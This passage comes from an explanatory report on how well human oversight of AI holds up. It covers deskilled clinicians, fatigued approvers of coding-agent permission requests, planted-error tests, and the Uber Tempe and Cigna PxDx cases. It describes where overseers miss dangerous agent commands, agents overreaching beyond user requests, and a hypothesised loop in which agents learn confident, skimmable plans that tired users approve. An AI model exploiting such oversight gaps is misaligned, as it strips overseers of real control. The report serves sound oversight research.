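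These results make a large, lasting loss less likely, but a smaller one is still possible. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a drop of about a quarter in their odds of finding a growth. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, too few to show much about them.

The Polish study tested doctors' unassisted work while they were using AI for other examinations, whereas the Norwegian study tested doctors after they had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may therefore be temporary. That would fit Osmani's idea that doctors changed their habits, and would be better news for hospitals because a habit should be easier to correct than a lost skill.

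Overseers are more like the Polish doctors, because they work with the AI every day. But neither study measured how often doctors using the AI noticed growths it had missed, and an overseer would need to notice such misses. Patients also may not be worse off overall, even if doctors lose some unaided skill. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of examinations with AI and 36.7% without. Some studies of everyday practice, including one at Zhou's hospital, have not found this benefit.

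### Whether oversight wears out the overseer

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because the design of AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. Users have to pursue their own goals while also approving the agent's actions, following a long stream of output and foreseeing what could go wrong. Like Bainbridge's control-room operators, they get less practice at the work and pay less attention. Current products mostly ask for approval without helping users judge what they are approving.

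Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well, and may train later versions on it. If a tired user approves a plan because it is confidently worded and easy to skim, training can favour similar plans, which give the next user even less reason to look closely.

The GitHub reviews fit this argument, but they would look much the same if the code had improved. Mitchell and colleagues propose a fall in how often an overseer disagrees with the agent as one warning sign, but disagreement could also fall because the agent has improved.

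Experienced Claude Code users interrupt more, which is a reason to doubt that users simply become passive, though the selection problem means it doesn't refute the argument. Mitchell and colleagues reject the idea that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, since an agent takes actions and a search engine only returns results to evaluate. Users do seem to adapt how they supervise, but we don't know whether they catch as many errors that way.

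The year-long study in radiation oncology supports the argument best. However, Passi is an author of both papers, and most of the study's evidence that clinicians lost skill comes from their own reports. The colonoscopy studies have mixed results.

The tutors' accounts suggest that overseers can also learn from the work. Some said they learned from the chats, and one used them to reflect on how to help students. The tutors were discouraged that their feedback seemed to change nothing. Faas and colleagues warn that an overseer who learns from a system may become less able to judge it independently.

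Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who used AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who oversaw an AI. The difference affects what an organisation should do. If skills fade because the AI does the work, overseers need regular practice without it. If the problem is long hours of approving, they need breaks and rotation, which may help with fatigue within a session but won't restore a skill that has faded over months. Mitchell and colleagues recommend all three, and also recommend that overseers record their own view before they see the agent's.

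The feedback loop is still a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking whether an agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. To confirm the whole loop, researchers would also need to know which approvals developers used in training.

Organisations could introduce unaided practice without waiting for that evidence, but the practice takes time they may have hoped to save. When a clinician in the radiation study asked for time to plan by hand, an administrator replied, "Good luck selling that when we're 15% faster."

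## Tests with planted errors

Yu and colleagues did not know which code changes on GitHub were faulty, so they could not tell whether reviewers had started letting more faulty code through. A tester who plants errors knows where they are. If the tester slips 20 wrong drafts into the benefit office's queue and the officers stop 12, their detection rate for those drafts is 60%. Unlike an override rate, this figure requires no estimate of how often the AI is wrong.

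*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) recommends such a test to any executive who reports human oversight as a safeguard. Airports have tested their baggage screeners this way for about 25 years.

### Fake weapons in real luggage

Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes the US Federal Aviation Administration's plan to add threat image projection to checkpoint X-ray machines. The software inserts a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and a message shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the fake image, since the passenger may be carrying a real threat. A message also appears when the screener misses a fake. Some systems insert a complete image of a stored bag instead of adding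 an item to the image of a passenger's bag.

The European Union's aviation security rules (2023) require that screeners get no warning that a fake image is coming, that the fakes appear in varied positions, and that they not interfere with the machine's normal operation. An airport that inserts images of whole bags needs enough of them that a screener is unlikely to see the same one twice within 12 months. National authorities must regularly check that the images are realistic and up to date.

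A high score on fakes is useful only if it predicts how well a screener finds real weapons. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million responses to fakes by 728 screeners at a European airport. They compared these with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on fakes had nearly 50% better odds of finding the real item. But screeners found 79% of the real items, a lower share than for the fakes. The scores are therefore better for comparing screeners than for predicting how many real weapons they would catch.

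One reason may be that some of the planted images look artificial. Riz à Porta and colleagues (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 screeners rate 600 images. About a third had a visible flaw, such as an item in an impossible position, or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but 8% of those with a bag. A screener who learns to recognise such flaws can score well without getting better at finding weapons.

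### Approving an agent's actions

In August 2026, Anthropic published a similar test of people supervising a coding agent. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and told them that it was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more requests.

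With so many testers, chance would move the overall figure by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage. But people tend to be more careful when they know someone is evaluating them. Anthropic also had an interest in a low figure, since it was arguing for auto mode. An outside vendor recorded the decisions, which makes a miscount unlikely, but the rate also depends on the choice of commands and setting.

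Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% describes the group, not individual testers. About one tester in seven may have read every request, or all of them may have read about one request in seven. An organisation would respond differently to these two situations, and would have to plant several errors per person to tell which one it had.

Detection also fell during sessions in a study of live airport screening described by CASRA (2018), a Swiss centre for security research. When the workload was high, detection of fakes began to decline after ten minutes. The first drop was only 2%, but the decline then accelerated. Fatigue or habit could explain the steeper fall among Anthropic's testers, but those who reached 50 requests may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. Randomising when the swap happens would not fully solve this, because slow testers might never reach the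 later requests.

People caught many more unwanted actions in two smaller experiments. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 Americans from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases, in which seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 60% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94% of the actions the task required.

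The 60% figure combines very different results for different actions. Of the 34 people in this group, 27 refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only four refused to let it make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. A test that planted only one of these errors would have produced a detection rate of 79% or 12%, depending on the error. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user is entitled to accept extra help, whereas a benefit officer is not entitled to accept a draft that breaks the rules.

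Another group wrote rules in advance for which kinds of action the assistant could take, had to ask about or must never take. This group blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked to approve each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but approved two-thirds of the overreach that the assistant asked them about. Yan cannot explain why they approved so much. The rule-writers felt about as much in control as the other participants, which is a good reason not to accept an overseer's sense of control as evidence of oversight.

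Reviewers also do better when they can see the information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each to review, half of them unsafe. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file and later asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so a reviewer can spot the problem only by connecting the request to an earlier step.

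Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the user's instructions and a full log approved 32.5%, and those who saw the same information organised around the action's consequences approved 24%. Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers the extra information. Organising it may have helped further, but with only 20 people per version, that difference could be due to chance.

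The organised version raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and volunteers using it approved 86% of the safe requests instead of 92%. Reviewers would wrongly refuse more requests where unsafe ones are rare. If 10 in every 1,000 requests were unsafe, a reviewer with the same rates would refuse about eight of them, along with about 140 safe ones.

### When people give up the right answer

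An overseer can have all the necessary information and still follow the AI. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians (counting 18 final-year medical students) to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. An AI system offered a suggestion for each recording, and participants had learned that it was 96% accurate in validation. But the researchers had edited the suggestions so that 90% were right in the first ten recordings, 60% in the second ten, 50% in the third and none in the last. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

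Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58% in the final block. Every suggestion in that block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. After the experiment, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

Half the participants had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, a common proposal for keeping people independent. In the final block this group did worse, getting 52% right compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's suggestion first. The answer-first group's initial answers were no worse at the end than at the beginning, so they still had the skill to do better and often abandoned a correct answer. Schlicker and colleagues found that participants' confidence in their own judgment declined sooner than their trust in the AI. They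 tentatively suggest that people mistakenly doubted themselves rather than the system.

With 24 people in each group, the result is too weak to show that judging first does harm, but it does show that judging first does not guarantee protection against the system's errors. The system also failed unusually quickly and completely, and participants had no patient to examine. In real work, clinicians would have more evidence but also more distractions. Asking for an initial answer is still useful in a test, because the tester can see whether an overseer missed an error or spotted it and then deferred to the system.

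Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether the AI label itself makes people defer. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work marked 5 out of 10, and told some that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong. The student deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could work out from a list showing which of the five parts of the answer were correct.

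When the student deserved 8, teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought a colleague had given the 5, and 1.6 points if they thought an algorithm had. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, subjects and locations, the error was 0.3 points (22%) larger under the AI label. When the student deserved 2, the label made no statistically significant difference.

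The AI label therefore had an effect only when the mark was harsh, and that effect was smaller than the effect of showing teachers a mark at all. Teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had given the mark. The checklist made the fair mark unusually easy to find. Goulas and colleagues point out that in real marking, ambiguity and fatigue could make teachers rely more on either the AI or their own judgment.

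### Designing a fair test

The results for teachers suggest planting errors in both directions. In the benefit office, some drafts would wrongly refuse support and others would wrongly grant it. The errors should also differ in kind, for example a misread payslip, an out-of-date rule and a missing fact. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005), in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, likewise recommend using a large library of representative items and considering the difficulty of each. The tester should report a separate detection rate for each kind of error, because an average can hide a kind that nobody catches.

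Realistic errors are easiest to find among the AI's actual mistakes. The office could take wrong drafts from successful appeals and change the personal details. Drafts that officers overrode are more convenient, but a test built only from them would be too easy because officers have already caught those errors. If officers start to catch nearly everything, the tester should replace the easiest items. Buser and colleagues suggest doing this when the average score approaches 90%.

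An officer who rejected every draft would catch every planted error, so the test also needs drafts known to be correct, to measure the false override rate. Buser and colleagues could not calculate an equivalent rate because the airport's system recorded only the total number of rejected bags, many of which screeners had rejected for things like oversized bottles of liquid. An airport that inserts whole stored bags can avoid this problem by including harmless ones.

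A planted error must not affect anyone outside the test. The benefit office could invent a claimant with a complete file and have the software remove the draft as soon as the officer signs or rejects it. The office could separately block letters and payments in case the removal fails. A conscientious officer might telephone the claimant, so the tester has to plan for that too, perhaps by having a colleague answer. Putting an error into a real claimant's draft is riskier. The correct draft would have to return to the queue for a proper review, just as a screener re-examines a bag without the fake gun, and the claimant would wait longer for a decision.

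Staff should know that the office runs such tests and what it does with the results, but not which drafts contain planted errors. The screeners studied by Buser and colleagues knew that fakes measured their performance. Screeners in the European Union who score below a threshold must have extra training, and some airports reward or penalise staff for their scores. The office should be slower to reward or penalise staff. An officer who has three minutes for a nine-minute check will miss errors however hard they try, and a penalty would not reduce the workload. Penalties also encourage staff to spend their time hunting for planted errors.

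Telling officers promptly about the errors they missed lets them learn from the test. It also teaches them what planted drafts look like, so the tester needs a supply of new ones.

### How many errors to plant

Suppose the office wants to show that an officer catches more than 80% of errors. The tester plants 14, and the officer catches them all. If the officer's true detection rate were exactly 80%, the chance of this would be 0.8 multiplied by itself 14 times:

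0.8¹⁴ = 0.044, or 4.4%

With a lower true rate, the chance would be even smaller. Because 4.4% is below the usual 5% limit, the tester can conclude that the rate is above 80%. Thirteen out of 13 would not be enough, because the chance would then be 0.8¹³, or 5.5%.

An officer who misses one error can still meet the standard, but only in a longer test. The table gives the smallest number of planted errors needed to show that an officer's detection rate is above each target at the 5% significance level.

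| Target detection rate | Errors needed if the officer misses none | Errors needed if the officer misses one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14 | 22 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |

The tester has to fix the number of planted errors in advance, because adding more after each miss until the result looks good would make the 5% limit meaningless. The calculation also assumes that each catch is independent of the others, so the errors can't be 14 copies of the same mistake. If 14 officers each catch one error, the result describes the office as a whole, and a few officers could still miss a lot.

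Failing the test is weaker evidence than passing it. An officer who catches 95% of errors would still miss at least one of the 14 in 51% of tests. A miss therefore means only that the test has not shown the officer's rate to be above 80%, not that the rate is below 80%.

Comparing officers with one another takes far more data. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences between them. About 100 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when the score has consequences for an individual. A standard formula predicts how reliability grows with the length of a test. If a test has reliability *r*, one that is *k* times as long has reliability

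*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Going from 0.7 to 0.9 requires a *k* of about 3.9, or roughly 390 fakes per screener. Estimates from the airport's own data ranged from 357 to 728, depending on the period. The number needed rose as most screeners came to score highly and the differences between them shrank.

In the benefit office, an officer reviews 120 drafts a day. If 2.9% contained a planted error, the same as the share of fakes at the airport, the officer would see about 3.5 a day. The tester could plant 14 in about four days but would need some 110 working days to plant 390, so a week of bad test results is a poor reason to discipline anyone.

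### From the laboratory to live work

The detection rate in an experiment can be higher or lower than in a real workplace. Half the requests in Hossain and colleagues' experiment were unsafe, which gave participants reason to stay suspicious. People are less likely to notice errors when errors are rare. Anthropic's testers had no project of their own to protect, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. None of these experiments lasted long enough to reproduce months of uneventful approvals.

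The rarity of errors can't fully explain poor detection. At the airport studied by Riz à Porta and colleagues, screeners caught 88% of the fakes, although airports usually add fakes to no more than 4% of bags. But screeners' main task at the X-ray machine is finding weapons, and the software immediately shows them every fake they miss. A programmer who approves an agent's commands is trying to finish something else and may never learn which approvals were mistakes. The benefit office could not safely use either figure to estimate its own detection rate.

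Planting errors in live work removes many of these differences. The officers work with their usual queue, software and interruptions, and they believe any draft may affect a real claimant. A tester can also spread the errors over mornings and afternoons, or quiet and busy weeks, to see when officers catch fewer of them.

But planting errors changes the work too. If the AI normally gets one draft in 1,000 wrong and the tester adds errors to another 3%, officers will encounter errors about 30 times as often. They may become more alert, which is one of the purposes of threat image projection, but their detection rate could fall again when the planting stops. Planting errors permanently at a low rate avoids this but takes longer to produce a result.

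Live planting also cannot make a poor imitation realistic. A covert test avoids this problem because it uses a real prohibited item. Buser and colleagues give two other reasons why fakes cannot replace covert tests: screeners who see only fake threats may assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates no fake, and covert tests can also assess bag searches and pat-downs. The benefit office could run a covert test by submitting a fictional claim through its ordinary application form, with facts that the AI is known to handle badly, so that the officer would face an error the AI had made itself. But the tester can only choose kinds of error that somebody has already discovered.

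## Investigations after harm or dispute

After a death or a lawsuit, investigators and courts can demand records that an organisation would never show a researcher. Journalists cannot, but employees sometimes give them internal documents. Nobody planted the errors in these cases, and the overseers usually did not know that anyone would later study their work.

### The safety operator in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was in the driver's seat. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which looks for the causes of accidents and does not assign blame.

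Uber required operators to watch the road and the automated driving system, with their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and to take over in an emergency. They also had to record unusual events on a tablet and were not allowed to use a phone. Vasquez had completed a three-week training course, and Uber's training included scenarios with jaywalking pedestrians.

Until the autumn of 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. Uber merged the jobs after it installed the tablet, which made recording simpler, and could then run more test cars. But the remaining operator had to look away from the road to use the tablet, and had no colleague who might notice a hazard or a lapse of attention.

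A camera inside the car recorded where Vasquez was looking. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone before setting off. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The table combines the camera's evidence with the car's own data and the NTSB's calculations.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
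| --- | --- |
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The system detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver could now be expected to see her |
| 2 | Last moment at which full braking would stop the car before it reached her |
| 1.2 | The system recognises an emergency and, by design, holds off braking for one second |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
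| 0.2 | The system sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer |

The system recognised the emergency too late for the car to stop. An operator who waited for the alert could have done almost nothing, so the role required watching the road independently. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

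Volvo had built the car with its own emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off to avoid radar interference and conflicting brake commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic.

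Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no interaction in the previous 19 minutes, and a streaming company's records showed that her account had played a television show for the whole trip. The camera did not capture the phone's screen, and the records can't prove that she was watching at every moment, since she could have been listening without looking. But the combined evidence is strong, and an interview alone would have produced a very different account.

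Video can mislead too. Billeaud and Snow report in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* that Vasquez told police Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The forward-facing video seems to support this, because Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggested.

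### The video that Uber rarely watched

Uber could have learned from its cabin videos how operators behaved before anyone died. Its managers said they spot-checked the videos infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber retrained nine and dismissed nine.

The company recorded only the checks that found a violation, so nobody can tell whether the 18 violations came from 20 checks or 2,000. To know how common violations are, a company also has to record the checks that find none.

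The NTSB found no evidence that anyone at Uber had reviewed Vasquez's videos before the crash. An auditor who read only her training and disciplinary records would have had no reason to worry. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, had never received a reprimand, and had earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. It also installed a camera system that alerts the operator and sends a report to a supervisor if the operator looks away for several seconds.

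### Cigna's doctors

In many US states, a health insurer's doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Regulators expect the doctor to examine the patient's records, check the insurer's policy and use medical judgment. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American insurers, refused claims through a system called PxDx.

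PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", is much simpler than a modern AI system. Its algorithm flags claims that do not match a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. According to former employees, doctors then signed the refusals in batches without seeing any patient records. One former employee, a doctor, said a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

Internal documents showed that doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in January and February. Spending even a minute on each would have taken about 2,000 hours, and a full-time employee works fewer than 350 hours in two months. So even if the 1.2-second average is far too low, this doctor could not have reviewed every claim properly.

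The counts come from a spreadsheet Cigna used to track its doctors' monthly output. Former doctors explained that the cases listed under the heading "PxDx" were refusals. Several of the former employees spoke anonymously, which makes their accounts harder to check. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said openly that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims. He was defending the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, so he had little reason to make the review sound worse than it was.

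Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it was "incorrect" that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It repeatedly declined to give further details. It also said it had created the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that the reviews took place after treatment, so nobody was denied care.

The system may well have sped up some payments, but that would not show that doctors reviewed the refusals. A Cigna presentation also suggests that saving money was a motive. In 2014 the company was paying claims for a nervous system test without reviewing them. It estimated that adding the test to the list would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, and it then added the test.

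The documents do not show how many refusals were wrong. Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so appeals would have exposed few mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed when Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal, citing van Terheyden's records, which showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer then found that the test had been necessary. The second doctor's review was apparently more thorough than the first, but it did not correct the mistake.

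The system's legality is also in dispute. A former executive said some colleagues had thought it might be in a "legal gray zone" but that Cigna's lawyers approved it. Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who rubber-stamped the software's output would have difficulty complying with state law.

The Hospitalist reports that two Cigna members filed a class action complaint in a federal court in California, alleging that the company had not given claims the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. The complaint gives the same 1.2-second average as ProPublica, so it should not count as separate confirmation. A log of which patient files the doctors opened would be better evidence, and a court could order Cigna to produce it.

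### Uber's review of suspected fraud

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts after accusing them of fraud. It argued that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour and that trained staff reviewed each case. Whether staff reviewed the cases mattered because EU data protection law gives people extra rights when a significant decision about them is solely automated.

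A lower court had accepted Uber's argument, but it was rejected on appeal. According to a summary by the London barristers' chambers Fountain Court, the appeal court found that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act" and that the decisions were therefore solely automated.

The court relied heavily on what Uber failed to show. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the deactivation case, notes that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers. Uber also gave no examples or counts of cases in which its risk team talked to a driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. If the team often changed the outcome after such conversations, Uber should have been able to produce some examples.

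But Uber may instead have said little to keep its methods of detecting fraud secret, as companies often do so that people cannot evade them. Eurofound (2023), an EU agency that studies working conditions, records that the court did not accept trade secrets as a reason to withhold information needed to explain the decisions. The ruling is therefore good evidence that Uber failed to prove its staff were meaningfully involved, but weaker evidence of what they did. The court did not watch them work, and some may have examined the accounts carefully.

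The Ola case was more about access to information. According to WageIndicator, the drivers asked about Ola's "fraud probability score", their earnings profiles and how the company allocated journeys. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on all three rulings, that the court granted most of the drivers' requests for information about the two companies' algorithms.

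Winning such an order does not guarantee that the company will hand over the records. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* reports that in October 2023 a court found Uber had not given two deactivated drivers the explanation it owed them. The penalty would grow by €4,000 for each further day of delay. ADCU, a drivers' union, helped bring the case, but Eurofound also records that Uber had failed to comply.

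In a 2026 collective claim published by Rechtspraak, the website of the Dutch courts, a drivers' rights foundation alleges that Uber sets drivers' pay and assigns rides without human intervention. These are one side's allegations, so they are not yet comparable with the findings in the other cases.

### The trips that nobody investigated

Vasquez's longest look away from the road lasted 26.5 seconds. It happened about 23 minutes before her car hit someone on the same stretch of road, and it had no consequences. The NTSB knows about it only because it investigated the crash.

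By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. Suppose operators looked at their phones on 5,000 of those trips, and one of the 5,000 ended in a death. The risk would be one death per 5,000 such trips. If they looked at their phones on only 50 trips, the risk would be one in 50. An investigation of the crash alone would find the same things in both cases. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to watch cabin videos from a random sample of uneventful trips.

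Disputed cases are also a selected sample. Few patients would pursue a $350 bill as far as van Terheyden did, and most deactivated drivers do not have a union to help them go to court. Their cases show that a failure can happen, but not how often it does. The Cigna spreadsheet is better evidence of scale because it covered the doctors' PxDx cases whether or not a patient disputed them. But journalists chose to investigate Cigna, and they would have had less reason to report on an insurer whose doctors read every file.

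### Warnings that look obvious afterwards

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed this in 1975 by giving people accounts of historical events and telling some of them the outcome. Those who were told rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it.

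Five days before the Tempe crash, an Uber manager sent a message that looks like a warning in hindsight. It complained about poorly vetted or trained backup drivers (Corbett, 2018, *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager*). The NTSB concluded that Vasquez's driving experience and knowledge of the system were not factors in the crash. Better instruction in how the system worked would therefore probably not have prevented it, although the manager may have been right about the operators in general.

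Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote that the sequence of events was "predictable except for the exact time and place". He had good reason to say this about phone use, since Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones. The collision was harder to foresee from the company's crash records. They listed 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the test car. A manager could have concluded that other drivers were the main danger. The records contained almost no information about whether operators were paying attention, because an operator's inattention usually doesn't lead to a crash.

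Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by working out what the overseer could have known at the time. The NTSB did this when it acknowledged that even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg while the car was still in the curve. The police visibility test was less fair to Vasquez. An officer drove towards the site at 5 miles per hour, looking for a colleague with a bicycle, and reported seeing the colleague from 637 feet away. People usually notice a pedestrian sooner when they expect to see one.

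In cases that depend on documents, investigators can also hide the outcome from reviewers. The fictional benefit office could mix drafts that led to harm with similar drafts that did not, and ask experienced officers which ones they would have questioned. If the officers questioned both kinds equally often, the harmful drafts probably did not look unusual when the original officer signed them.

### The moral crumple zone

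The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas this person protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, after which much of the blame fell on the operators and pilots.

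The legal aftermath in Tempe fits this pattern. In 2019 a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber and recommended that police investigate Vasquez further (Fortune, 2019). She was later charged with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Billeaud and Snow. Her lawyers had argued that Uber shared responsibility because it had not put a second employee in the car and had deactivated the automatic emergency braking (Evans, 2023, *Uber Driver Pleads Guilty in Self-Driving Crash*).

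The description fits Vasquez only partly. She had a clear view of the road and working controls, and she would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been watching. Of the four conditions Sterz and colleagues set out, she had access to the knowledge she needed and the power to act. The job made it hard to stay attentive, and former Uber operators told CityLab (2018) about long hours of staying alert with little to stimulate them. But Vasquez was about two and a half hours into her shift and had driven for only about 45 minutes of it. She also put the phone in place before she set off, so long hours at the wheel do not explain what she did.

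Uber had also made her lapse much more dangerous by removing the colleague who might have noticed it, switching off the automatic braking that might have compensated, and leaving the videos mostly unwatched. The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. The probable cause alone does not explain why nobody else was in a position to correct her mistake.

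Cigna's doctors are a less clear example. Their names appeared on the refusal letters, although executives had designed the process and the company measured how fast the doctors worked. As qualified professionals, they could have objected or opened some files, but no doctor could have reviewed 121,000 claims in two months.

In the Amsterdam case, the court asked whether Uber had shown that its staff's involvement was meaningful, so the responsibility fell on the company and the drivers did not have to identify a careless employee. A criminal court, by contrast, is a poor place to find out whether a defendant's job was possible to do, because it has to decide whether the defendant is guilty.

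## Auditing a claim of human oversight

An organisation can commission an audit to find out, before a death or a lawsuit, whether its overseers can do their job. The audit compares the organisation's claim of human oversight with the overseers' actual work, combining interviews, observation, records and planted errors. The law provides part of the standard for the audit.

### What the law requires

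Two articles of the EU AI Act set out most of its rules on human oversight of high-risk systems. Under Article 14, providers must design a system so that people can oversee it effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

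Neither article applies to these systems yet. The rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but six days before that date an amending law postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as the one in the fictional benefit office, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Most of the technical standards for high-risk systems are also unfinished.

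Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, already restricts decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and rest solely on automated processing. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining automated decision-making* that European regulators do not count a "token review" as human involvement. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it "draws strongly" on it. Whether a bank does so depends partly on how its staff behave, so work-as-done can determine who is legally responsible.

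The United Kingdom replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. A decision there now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator, says that for involvement to be meaningful, the reviewer should understand the system, consider the relevant data, have the authority to change the decision, and review it while a change is still possible. These criteria apply to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. The organisation should also record how the reviewer took part. The guidance will inform a statutory code, now the responsibility of the Information Commission, which replaced the ICO in September.

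Most of these requirements concern the overseer's powers and competence. The UK draft comes closest to requiring performance, because the reviewer has to consider the data each time. But none of the rules sets a minimum detection rate. Even if the benefit office trained its officers well and gave them full authority, they could still miss two errors in three. Gaube and colleagues' definition is more demanding, because it judges oversight by how far it reduces harm.

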